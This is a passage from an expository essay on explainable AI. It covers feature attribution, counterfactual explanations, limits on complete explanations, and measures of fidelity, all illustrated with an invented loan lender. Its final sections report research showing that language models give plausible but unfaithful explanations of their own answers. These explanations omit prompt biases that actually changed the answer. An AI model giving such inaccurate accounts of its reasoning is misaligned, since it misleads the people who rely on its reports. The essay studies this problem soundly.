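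If the baseline is an applicant with none of the three features, the contributions of the refused applicant's features must add up to 0.90. One way to find them is to start from the baseline and add her features one at a time. If debt comes first, it raises the score by 0.2, and the postcode then adds 0.6. If the postcode comes first, it adds nothing, because a flagged postcode raises the score only when combined with debt, and debt then adds 0.8. Job history adds 0.1 whenever it comes. SHAP uses *Shapley values*, which are each feature's average contribution over all six possible orders.

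| How to divide the 0.90 | Debt | Postcode | Job history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add debt before postcode | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Add postcode before debt | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley values) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Every row adds up to 0.90, so every row is complete in this sense. The lender could therefore publish the middle row and tell the applicant that her postcode contributed nothing, even though she would have got the loan at another address.

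Integrated gradients avoids choosing an order by changing all the features together. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, measures at each point how steeply the output responds to each feature, and averages the results:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Applying this to the loan requires treating the features as if they could take any value between 0 and 1. A fraction α of the way along the line, the slope for debt is 0.2 + 0.6α, which averages 0.5. The slope for the postcode is 0.6α, which averages 0.3, and the slope for job history is always 0.1. These averages happen to equal the Shapley values.

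By itself, the rule about the sum would allow the lender to assign all 0.90 to job history. Sundararajan and colleagues exclude such results with further rules. A feature that the model ignores must get zero, and if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution must be the sum of its contributions in those two. Together these rules fix the share of job history at 0.1, but they don't settle how to divide the 0.6 that debt and postcode produce jointly. A symmetry rule, which gives equal credit to features that play the same part, divides it equally.

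Even then, reasonable methods can disagree. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers. If the first rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to the first number, while Shapley values attribute half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers seems "somewhat subjective".

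A more serious problem is that people rely on attributions for information that a sum doesn't contain. Imagine a different lender whose model uses only income. It returns a refusal score of 0.6 for both the baseline income of £20,000 and an applicant's income of £40,000. Income's contribution must equal the difference between the two scores, so it is zero. But the score might fall to 0.1 at £41,000, and the applicant would want to know that.

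Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. They consider a user who has only the attributions and wants to infer how the output would change if one feature changed slightly. The user can't count on doing better than random guessing if the method obeys the sum rule and treats features separately in models where they don't interact, and if the model could be any member of a reasonably rich class, such as neural networks. Increasing a feature with a positive contribution may not increase the output, and a feature with a contribution of zero may still affect it.

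People do draw these conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem is about the worst case. Someone who knows more about the model, for example that it is linear, can learn a lot from attributions. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets, and they recommend the simpler approach of running the model on many changed versions of the input. For the refused applicant, one extra run with a different postcode gives 0.35, which answers the question that the middle row of the table obscures.

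The sum rule is still useful when the number itself matters. Sundararajan and colleagues mention insurance premiums, and a customer who pays a £90 surcharge can reasonably expect the listed reasons to account for all of it. But satisfying the rule shows only that the list accounts for the full amount.

### Every way the output could have been different

Counterfactual explanations directly answer the applicant's question about moving house, but each one covers only one way of changing the result. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a woman with an income of €50,000 whose bank refuses her a loan. The bank tells her she would have got it with an income of €100,000. This may be true even though she would also have got the loan on her actual income if she had been a man.

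Asher and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the bank's answer is partial. It doesn't list the other facts about her that must stay the same, such as having no conviction for fraud. It doesn't give all the conditions that lead to a loan for people in general. And it leaves out other changes that would have reversed the decision in her own case. The last gap is the dangerous one, because whenever several changes would have worked, the bank can mention only the harmless one and still give an answer that is entirely true.

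The invented lender's letter has this gap because it mentions her debts but not her postcode. Counterfactuals about both would together give a complete account of how she could have been approved, since every approved applicant in the table of eight differs from her in debts, postcode or both.

Asher and colleagues call the set of all true counterfactuals about a case its complete local explanation. They point out that with hundreds of features, this set could be far too large for anyone to grasp. Suppose a lender checks twenty warning signs and refuses anyone who has more than ten of them. An applicant with all twenty would have to remove ten, and there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten. A full list would be useless to her. But the sentence "we refuse anyone with more than ten of these twenty warning signs" contains the same information, so a complete explanation can be short if the model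 follows a simple rule.

The set is harder to summarise when further changes can reverse the decision again. Asher and colleagues imagine someone who would get a loan on €100,000, wouldn't get it if she also had a conviction for fraud, and would get it if a court then overturned the conviction and she received a medal. They count these reversals to measure how complex an explanation has to be. In the invented lender's model, the decision reverses only once. After the applicant lowers her debts or moves, no change to her other features brings back the refusal.

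The complete set is usually too much, so they propose a smaller one. People ask for an explanation when a decision surprises them, so the explanation should correct the mistaken or missing belief behind the surprise. If the applicant thought that lenders looked only at debts and jobs, she needs the counterfactual about her postcode. The explanation must also reveal any *prejudicial factor* that affected the decision, whether or not she asked about it. The bank would have to tell her about the effect of her sex.

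Completeness therefore depends on the recipient, but not on whether she accepts the explanation. The counterfactuals she needs depend on what she believed beforehand, and the model determines whether they are true. The explanation must also disclose prejudice, even if she is satisfied before it does.

The proposal depends on someone deciding which factors are prejudicial, because this can't be determined mathematically. Asher and colleagues recognise that such a factor may be missing from the model's inputs while a combination of other features picks out the same people. If nearly everyone in the flagged postcodes belongs to one ethnic group, the lender could still truthfully say that its model doesn't use ethnicity. A list of counterfactuals about debts, postcodes and jobs would include the relevant fact, but a reader would need to know who lives in those postcodes to recognise it.

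### Leaving out what the recipient knows

Another way to shorten a complete explanation is to leave out what its recipient already knows. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl in which an explanation of an event consists of the causes that the recipient doesn't already know.

By this standard, the lender's letter left out the most informative fact, which was that the lender had flagged the applicant's postcode. She didn't know that, but she did know about the high debts the letter cited, and she probably knew that lenders dislike them.

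But the lender would have to know what she knows. Madumal and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming nothing about the recipient. They studied a program that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings and fight. A complete explanation of one of its actions follows the chain of causes from the action to every reward it might bring. Their *minimally complete explanation* keeps only the first and last links of the chain. If someone asks why the program built a supply depot instead of barracks, the answer is that doing so gives it more supply depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

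In an experiment with 120 people, these explanations were better than the alternatives at helping participants predict what the program would do, though they had no statistically significant effect on trust. So an explanation can leave out the middle of a chain and still be useful. But keeping only the two ends is a rule of thumb, and it may omit the fact that matters. If a lender's model used a postcode to estimate wealth, and that estimate to calculate a risk score, an applicant might object most to the wealth estimate, which the rule would leave out.

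### A limit on complete and faithful explanations

All of these proposals shorten a complete explanation by leaving something out. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, ask whether an explanation could be short and leave nothing out. They prove that four things can't all hold at once: the task is complex, the system is good at it, the explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour, and people can interpret the explanation.

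The theorem relates three quantities. The first is *log perplexity*, −log Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability that the system returns the output y for the input x. A good system gives the right output a high probability, and therefore a low log perplexity.

The second is the length of a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use its text to calculate, to any desired precision, the probability of every output the system might give to x. They write |e| for the explanation's length in characters and L for the largest number of digits a computer needs to store one character.

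The third is *conditional Kolmogorov complexity*, C(y | x), the length of the shortest computer program that produces y when given x. If y is a copy of x, the program is very short. If y is a long string of random digits unrelated to x, the program has to contain essentially the whole string.

Averaged over the inputs X that the system meets and the right outputs Y, the theorem is

E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c

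where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system. If the right outputs are complex and the system is good at producing them, the right-hand side is large and the first term is small, so the explanation has to be long.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a computer program:

1. From the explanation, a fixed program can calculate the probability of every output the system might give to x.
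2. Lay these outputs end to end along a line of length 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. To pick out y, it is enough to name a point in its stretch, and a longer stretch needs fewer digits. An output with a probability of 1/8 needs about three binary digits, and in general y needs about −log Q(y | x).
3. The explanation, these digits and a fixed decoding program are together enough to produce y from x.
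4. They therefore can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so, whose length is C(y | x).

The extra logarithm pays for marking where the explanation stops and the digits start.

### How much the theorem rules out

Suzuki and Wang conclude that in most applications people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter to them. This is one argument for the proposal to give up completeness before fidelity. But their theorem restricts explanations of single outputs much less than the paper's title suggests.

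An explanation can be completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense without giving any reason for the output. Given the refused applicant's three features, the lender's model always outputs "refuse", so that word alone is a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour for that input. This is the bank's answer that "the algorithm's output was no", which Besold and Uckelman rightly said explains nothing. Suzuki and Wang note that one can also count the system's internal states as part of its output, and the theorem then applies to explanations of those states too.

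The explanation that the theorem requires for one input also has a maximum length. A program can always contain y and print it, so C(y | x) can't exceed the length of y by more than a constant. For a loan decision, y is a single bit, while for a 500-word chatbot answer it is about 2,800 characters, or 22,400 bits at eight bits per character. So the theorem can't require an explanation of the chatbot's behaviour on that question to be much longer than the answer. It will usually require much less, because ordinary text has patterns that a program can exploit and the log perplexity of a long answer makes up part of the total.

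Suzuki and Wang extend the result to whole systems, where it is more powerful. They observe that a description of everything a system does can't be much shorter than a description of what it does with any one input. That is still a weak requirement, but their proof gives a stronger one if it treats many questions as a single long input. For example, a system might store the eight-digit telephone numbers of a million people, all assigned at random. A faithful account of its answer to one question needs only eight digits. But the million answers contain about 27 million patternless binary digits, and any complete description of the system has to include them in some form.

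Like a telephone directory, a large language model can answer questions about a huge number of unrelated facts, so it is very plausible that no short text describes everything the model does. Suzuki and Wang can't confirm this by measurement, because nobody can calculate the complexity of the task in practice. Their evidence is that no one managed to write good text-generating programs before very large models existed.

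They also assume that people can't interpret a long explanation. They estimate that someone reading nonstop for a year would read about 4 billion binary digits, while a model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, typically takes up 16 billion. They consider the objection that a long text can be easy to understand if it is repetitive, such as "01" written a million times. They answer that a one-line program would describe the same text, so a short explanation would exist.

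Nobody can read a model's parameters from beginning to end, but people find dictionaries and legal codes useful without reading them through. A long description of a lender's model could help an applicant if she could look up "postcode" in its index. Parameters are useless to her mainly because they have no such index, not because there are so many of them.

Finally, the theorem covers only explanations that are exactly right, and exactness can require a much longer explanation. In an appendix, Suzuki and Wang construct pairs of nearly identical probability distributions in which one has a short description and the other needs an arbitrarily long one. They do this by moving a tiny amount of probability to an output that takes very long to specify. The short description is therefore almost entirely accurate for the second distribution too.

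In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) studies this trade-off by treating an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. For each level of complexity, he defines the smallest error that any explanation of that complexity can achieve. The error can reach zero only if the explanation is at least as complex as the shortest program that computes the same function as the model. This is nearly true by definition, and such an explanation can still be smaller than the model itself. A neural network with a million parameters might have learned only the rule about twenty warning signs.

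Rao measures error in two ways, on average and in the worst case. The rule "we refuse people with high debts and approve everyone else" is wrong about two of the eight possible applicants. If hardly anyone from outside the flagged postcodes applies, its average error is close to zero. Its worst-case error is still the maximum possible, because it gives the opposite of the true decision for anyone with high debts who applies from elsewhere. Rao also proves that an explanation that must be accurate only in a limited region can be much simpler than one that must be accurate everywhere.

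### What a recipient can reasonably demand

No one can demand the whole causal story, because it has no end. But the applicant can ask follow-up questions, and she can reasonably expect the lender to answer those about its model. A first answer that is too brief does less harm if she can get more of the story when she wants it.

It is reasonable to demand a complete description of a small model. The invented lender can describe all its decisions in one sentence, so it has no excuse for sending the shorter letter. For a large neural network, the only complete description may be its parameters. An auditor can use those to run tests, but an applicant would learn nothing from them.

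It is easy to provide a list of contributions that add up to the model's output, and a list that doesn't add up is flawed unless it comes with a reason. But a lender shouldn't be able to meet a demand for completeness just by providing a list that adds up, because such a list can still assign zero to a postcode that affected the output.

The most useful demand is for all the counterfactuals within a stated range, so that a lender, for example, cannot report only the least embarrassing one. If the lender's model uses 200 yes-or-no features, it would take 200 runs of the model to test each one-feature change to an application, and another 19,900 to test every pair of changes. A computer can do this quickly, and the lender could then report every change that would have reversed the decision, grouping those that follow a common rule.

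The range of changes tested matters because too narrow a search can miss the reasons altogether. Suppose a stricter lender refuses anyone who has high debts *or* lives in a flagged postcode. If an applicant has both, no single change would reverse the decision. A complete list of single changes that would reverse it would therefore be empty, even though her debts and her postcode were each enough for a refusal. Testing pairs of changes would reveal both reasons. *Explainability Fact Sheets* recommends that an explanation with known gaps come with enough context for the user to judge how far it applies. Here, the lender could add a sentence to the letter telling the applicant which changes it had tested and which it had not.

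## What it means for an explanation to be faithful to the model

Computer scientists usually describe fidelity as a relation between an explanation and the model, independent of the reader. A letter that lists every change a lender tested is still a bad explanation if it misreports the results. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers must keep fidelity separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

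An explanation can be convincing to people or faithful to the model without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg mention programs trained on human-written explanations to produce similar ones for a model's decisions. Their explanations are likely to sound like what a person would say, but the training doesn't require them to match what the model computed.

They also imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in this case. A judge would probably ignore an unconvincing explanation or ask for a better one, but a convincing one gives the judge no reason to look further, even if the model relied on something the defendant could have challenged. If the model had good grounds that the explanation misreported,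 the outcome might have been the same anyway. But the judge can't tell whether the grounds were good if the explanation is the only evidence of them.

### Why ratings do not measure fidelity

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model, since anyone who understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. People who rate explanations don't see the model's computation, so they can only compare an explanation with the reasons they would have expected. In the cancer scan example, where the model relied on the name of the hospital, they might well prefer a heatmap that highlighted a tumour to an accurate one that highlighted the name.

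Comparing explanations with answers people prepared in advance has the same drawback. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that supported the right answer. For one collection, made up of reports on clinical trials, they ranked the words in each report by *attention*, the weight that one part of the network gave to each word, and compared this ranking with others.

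| Ranking of words in the trial reports | Match with passages people marked (1 is perfect) | Average fall in the model's confidence when the top words are deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 |
| Gradients | 0.016 | 0.046 |
| Random | 0.014 | −0.001 |

Attention picked out the passages that people thought important, but deleting those words affected the model's output no more than deleting random ones. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, hardly matched people's choices but picked words that affected the output slightly more. This is an extreme case, because the model was bad at the task. On film reviews, which the model classified very well, attention again matched people's choices best, while the words chosen by LIME had more effect on the prediction.

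Testing whether an explanation helps people do their work does not establish that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would not show how the model reached any answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from plausibility and fidelity.

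People can help measure fidelity if their answers are scored against what the model actually does. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test called forward simulation, in which participants see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will do. Kim's questions to the refused applicant work the same way, so the applicant's opinion of the letter doesn't affect the result.

### Tests that scramble the model

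*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that researchers who judge explanations by eye can also go wrong. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. The simplest kind, a gradient map, shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values during the calculation.

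The researchers replaced the numbers a network had learned with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change. Gradient maps did, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same, even when the whole network was random. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned what digits look like.

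These maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced very similar pictures. In the loan case, the equivalent would be a lender that replaced its formula with random numbers but kept sending everyone in debt the same letter about their debts.

Later work has found problems with the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that maps of pure noise score very well, because two unrelated samples of noise have little in common. They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the later layers are random. If the earlier layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the later layers can't either, so the map should still show the grass as irrelevant. But a map that stays the same when every layer is random still fails the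 test.

Binder and colleagues also compared the maps by blurring the regions that each map ranked highest and measuring how the classifier's score changed. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient maps, although it had done worse when the researchers scrambled the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks on which the two methods do equally well even in a modified scrambling test, so some of the original failures may have come from the choice of task. Researchers still use the scrambling test, but *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, uses it only to supplement other evidence.

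Newer methods can also produce convincing results from a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested *sparse autoencoders*, which split a language model's internal activity into thousands of components in the hope that each represents a recognisable concept. A second language model describes each component, and researchers score the description by how well it predicts what the component responds to. In many settings, descriptions of components from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones.

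The descriptions may still have been accurate. Components from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular words, and a random network passes on some of the structure of the text it receives. But a high score doesn't show that the method has found anything the model learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known components. In the more realistic version of the test, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of the components, although their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. On real language models, autoencoders with parts fixed at or near random values scored almost as high for interpretability as fully trained ones (0.87 compared with 0.90).

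*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to the people's emotions. The paper recommends that researchers run an analysis on a randomised network before trusting its results on a trained one. If the two networks give similar results, there is strong reason to doubt that the explanation is faithful, though a difference between them doesn't prove that it is.

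### Agreement with a simpler rule

If an explanation is itself a rule for making decisions, one can measure how often it gives the same decision as the model. Jacovi and Goldberg note that some researchers reserve the word "fidelity" for this rate of agreement. The rate depends on which cases one includes.

Suppose that 10% of the invented lender's applicants have high debts and live in a flagged postcode, 4% only have high debts, 20% only live in a flagged postcode, and 66% have neither.

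| Rule | Agreement on the 8 possible inputs | Agreement on actual applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if debt is high | 6 of 8 | 96% |
| Refuse if the postcode is flagged | 6 of 8 | 80% |
| Approve everyone | 6 of 8 | 90% |
| Refuse if debt is high and the postcode is flagged | 8 of 8 | 100% |

The lender could truthfully report that the rule about debt matches its model for 96% of applicants, even though the rule leaves out the role of the postcode. The figure is high only because few people with high debts apply from other postcodes. Among all applicants with high debts, the rule agrees with the model for 10 out of every 14, or 71%. A rule can even have high agreement without mentioning anything about the applicants, since "approve everyone" agrees with the model 90% of the time.

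An explanation can match the model's decision on every actual applicant and still be unfaithful to the model. Suppose the model refuses people with high debts in a flagged postcode, and all of them, but no other applicants, have accounts at the same bank. The rule "refuse that bank's customers" would match every decision, although the model has no information about banks. A tester would notice the mistake only by making up applicants, such as someone with the same debts and postcode but a different bank.

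Even if an explanation matched the model's decision on every possible input, it might not describe how the model reaches those decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They don't commit to this assumption, and the loan case gives a reason to be cautious about it. The lender could replace its formula with a stored list of the eight decisions, and no test of its decisions would reveal the change. The change would matter to an engineer who had to repair the program, though probably not to an applicant.

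Afroogh and colleagues argue that a surrogate for a black-box model is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The rule about debt doesn't fit either description very well. It is unfaithful, but anyone with the formula can say exactly where it fails, so it is usable everywhere else. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend judging faithfulness by degree in this way. They expect that critics can always find some input on which a simplified explanation fails, so they prefer to establish which models, tasks and inputs it is faithful enough for.

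### Keeping and removing features

Most explanations aren't rules that make decisions. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for rationales. Let s(x) be the model's score, on input x, for the output being explained, R the rationale, x_R the input with only the features in R, and x_−R the input without them.

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x_R)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x_−R)

Sufficiency is the score lost when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the score lost when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. DeYoung and colleagues designed both measures for text, but researchers also use them on tables of data. For example, *CID* (2025) uses them to compare explanation methods on a heart dataset. For the refused applicant, who scores 0.95, removing a feature means setting it to zero.

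| Rationale | Score with only these features | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt and postcode | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Debt and job history | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Postcode and job history | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The best rationale by sufficiency is debt and postcode, the pair that actually leads to refusal. The best rationale by comprehensiveness is debt and job history, although job history never changes a decision. This is because postcode adds to the score only in combination with debt. Once debt is removed, removing postcode has no further effect, while removing job history lowers the score by another 0.1.

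DeYoung and colleagues intended comprehensiveness to measure whether a rationale includes all the features needed for the prediction. The winning rationale here omits a feature even though the lender would have approved the loan if that feature had been absent.

If each feature simply added a fixed amount to the score, both measures would rank rationales in the same order. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness would add up to the same total for every rationale, so the one with the lowest sufficiency would also have the highest comprehensiveness. For debt and postcode, the two results add up to 0.90, the difference between the applicant's score and that of someone with none of the features. For debt and job history, they add up to 1.50 because both results include the joint effect. Jacovi and Goldberg list independent contributions as another common assumption behind tests of fidelity, and say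 it has been justifiably criticized.

Both measures also depend on the length of the rationale. A rationale that included all three of the applicant's features would get a perfect sufficiency score of 0 and match the best comprehensiveness score, but she couldn't tell from it which features mattered. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the length or average the scores over several lengths.

Removing features can also make an input unlike anything in the model's training data. An applicant with no debt is ordinary, but when half the words in a sentence are deleted, the model's score may fall just because the input is so unusual.

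### What the disagreement is about

Measures of fidelity often conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite research showing that several popular measures correlate only weakly, and that the explanation method one measure ranks highest is often the one another ranks lowest. They advise researchers to use several measures and report where these disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that measures can conflict even on a single output, by constructing a model and three explanations of one of its outputs, each of which is the most faithful by a different measure.

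They then try to identify what the measures disagree about. They show that eight existing measures have the same form,

Faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)]

in which each ω is a *comparison* between the input and an altered version of it. The *assessment rule* ℓ determines how well the model's response to that comparison fits the explanation, and the *aggregation rule* A combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. For sufficiency, the altered input keeps only the features in the rationale, and a higher remaining score counts in the explanation's favour. For comprehensiveness, the altered input lacks those features, and a lower remaining score counts in its favour. There is only one comparison in each case, so the average is the assessment itself.

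The choice of comparisons can reverse the ranking of two explanations even when the assessment rule stays the same. The *infidelity* measure treats feature attributions as predictions of how far the score will fall when features change, and averages the squared errors. For example, the refused applicant's debt, postcode and job history have Shapley values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A second attribution assigns each feature the amount the score falls when only that feature is removed, giving 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1.

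| Comparisons | Infidelity of Shapley values | Infidelity of one-at-a-time values |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each feature separately | 0.06 | 0 |
| Remove all three together | 0 | 0.36 |

The one-at-a-time values are better for an applicant who wants to know what would happen if she changed one thing. But they add up to 1.5, so dividing up the 0.9 difference requires Shapley values, which add up to 0.9 by design.

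Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such disagreements. Researchers might have rival concepts of fidelity, as people have rival concepts of fairness. They might be measuring the same quantity with different amounts of error. Or they might share a requirement that is incomplete until someone fills in the details, which is the explanation Shanklin and colleagues prefer. Similarly, the distance between two towns can be measured by road or in a straight line. Both figures can be exact, and neither rests on a mistaken idea of distance, but a driver needs the distance by road.

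Shanklin and colleagues mainly argue that a statement can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and that explanations such as "debt and job history" don't make one. This explanation could mean that the score depends heavily on these features, or that they are enough for a high score. The model's behaviour confirms the first claim but contradicts the second, so someone has to decide which claim to assess. Shanklin and colleagues think this decision should depend on the form of the explanation, the rules about what it must disclose, and the purposes it serves. They apply this approach to the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse.

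Their case is persuasive for the measures they cover, but all of those measures compare a model's scores on different inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg describe fidelity as accuracy about the model's reasoning process, which is a different and more demanding idea. The false story that a clerk makes the lender's decisions would do well in any test of behaviour, because it agrees with the model on every input. Shanklin and colleagues mention that rival concepts of fidelity could differ on this point, so some disagreements may be about the concept after all.

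### Where context enters

If Shanklin and colleagues are right, fidelity also depends on context, though people who want faithful explanations often see it as the objective alternative to letting the audience decide. Nobody can say how faithful an explanation such as "debt and job history" is without knowing what it is for.

Fidelity still doesn't depend on whether the recipient accepts the explanation. None of the three components refers to anyone's satisfaction, and once they are fixed, the result depends only on the model. The one-at-a-time values have zero infidelity when the applicant removes one feature at a time, whether or not she is happy with them. Similarly, in van Fraassen's theory, context determines what someone is asking, and the facts then determine whether an answer is true.

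*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reaches a similar position from statistics. It describes an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the original model. Researchers first choose which questions matter, what kinds of explanation to consider, and how to measure errors. Their purpose guides these choices, and no single set is correct for every purpose. But once they have chosen, finding the best explanation becomes an "objective inference problem".

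There may still be more than one best explanation. If all the questions are about people in flagged postcodes, "refuse if debt is high" and the lender's full rule both give the correct answer to every one. More questions about people in those postcodes would never distinguish the two rules, but one about someone with high debts who lives elsewhere would. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well rather than picking one arbitrarily.

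The recipient does have some influence, because the way she understands the words affects what the explanation claims. If nearly everyone who reads "the reasons were your debts and your job history" takes it to mean that those two facts were enough for a refusal, then the lender has told them something false. It can't defend the statement by saying that it meant the claim behind comprehensiveness. But readers' understanding affects what any statement claims, and how a reader understands a sentence is separate from whether she likes it.

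### An explainer with something to hide

So much choice could make fidelity useless as a check on anyone with an interest in the result. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge research showing that providers can exploit the ambiguity of post hoc explanations to select ones that are hard to contest. The invented lender could adopt comprehensiveness as its measure, tell the applicant that the main reasons were her debts and job history, and correctly point out that this rationale scores 0.90 while the one with her postcode scores 0.80.

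The lender could not justify citing a missed payment or a star sign in this way, because changing either has no effect on the score in any comparison. Requiring fidelity therefore rules out reasons the model never used, while requiring only that the recipient accept the explanation does not. But a lender that wants to hide its use of postcodes doesn't need to invent a reason, because it can cite other features that its model does use.

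By asking only about flagged postcodes, the lender can make its rule about debt as good as the full rule, but not better. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, if some explanation answers every question exactly, removing questions can only add to the explanations that do so. The lender could get further by restricting the kinds of explanation it considers. If it allows only rules that mention a single feature, perhaps because applicants prefer short letters, the full rule is excluded and the rule about debt beats the rule about postcodes by 96% to 80%.

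The paper concedes that its framework does not prevent such choices, but it requires researchers to report them so that readers can recognise a restriction as an assumption rather than a finding. These reports would help an auditor more than the applicant, who is unlikely to know what a restricted set of explanations is or why it matters.

Reporting several measures, as Sarpong and Commey advise, would be a stronger safeguard. Debt and postcode score best on sufficiency and only 0.10 below the best on comprehensiveness. Debt and job history score best on comprehensiveness but 0.50 below the best on sufficiency. A lender that had to publish both figures would struggle to defend leaving out the postcode. The safeguard works less well when every candidate explanation scores badly on some measure, because someone must then decide which failure matters more.

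A measure must be justified by the purpose of giving the explanation, not by whatever the explainer hopes to achieve. If the letter is supposed to let applicants see whether the lender treats their neighbourhood fairly, a measure that ranks job history above the postcode is unsuitable, however convenient it is for the lender. Purposes can conflict, and Shanklin and colleagues leave one such conflict unresolved in their case study. It would therefore be safer for a regulator or another outside party to choose the measure before the lender knows which explanation will score best.

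## When a language model explains its own answers

An auditor can check the invented lender's letters against its formula because the two are separate. Suppose the lender replaced the formula with a language model that reads each application, makes a decision and then writes the letter. The same system would produce both the refusal and its explanation, and the auditor would have no formula to check the explanation against.

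Acceptance and fidelity are hardest to tell apart when a language model explains its own answers. The letter would be clear and polite, and the model could answer the applicant's follow-up questions. Developers also train language models to produce text that people rate highly. But a fluent letter needn't describe the decision, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a fluent one about a decision another model had made. Still, a model that explains its own answer contains whatever led to that answer, so its explanation might include things no outside observer could work out.

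### Training on approval

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that the usual way of training language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. A model first learns from human writing, so its explanations resemble those that people write. Developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's responses and training makes the kinds they approve of more likely. Since these people can't see the model's computation, they can reward an explanation for sounding right but not for matching what the model did.

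This shows that the training rewards plausibility directly and fidelity only incidentally, if at all. It doesn't show that models become less faithful as they become more plausible. Agarwal and colleagues only suggest that the two aims could conflict, and they illustrate this with a few GPT-3.5 responses instead of comparing models before and after training. The aims do conflict when the real reason for an answer would put people off, as the lender's use of postcodes might. But if a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's debts, the faithful explanation is also the plausible one, so rewarding plausibility would reinforce fidelity too.

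Later evidence doesn't suggest a general conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* examined versions of the language model Olmo 3 from different points in its training, and the results indicate that fidelity may increase during post-training. Developers usually apply human feedback in this later phase, but they also use other kinds of training, so the increase may have another cause. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) also cite a study in which RLHF made explanations more faithful in some settings, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*.

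### Influences that explanations leave out

Much of the evidence against self-explanations comes from a test that Miles Turpin and colleagues devised in 2023. They put something in the prompt that favoured one answer, such as a suggestion from the user or worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). If this changed the model's answer and the explanation didn't mention it, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

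Even the order of the options can change a model's answer and its explanation. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. It chose option (B), "plausible", with the explanation that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose (B) again, which now meant "implausible", with the explanation that midfielders don't usually take throws. Either explanation might satisfy a reader who saw only that one.

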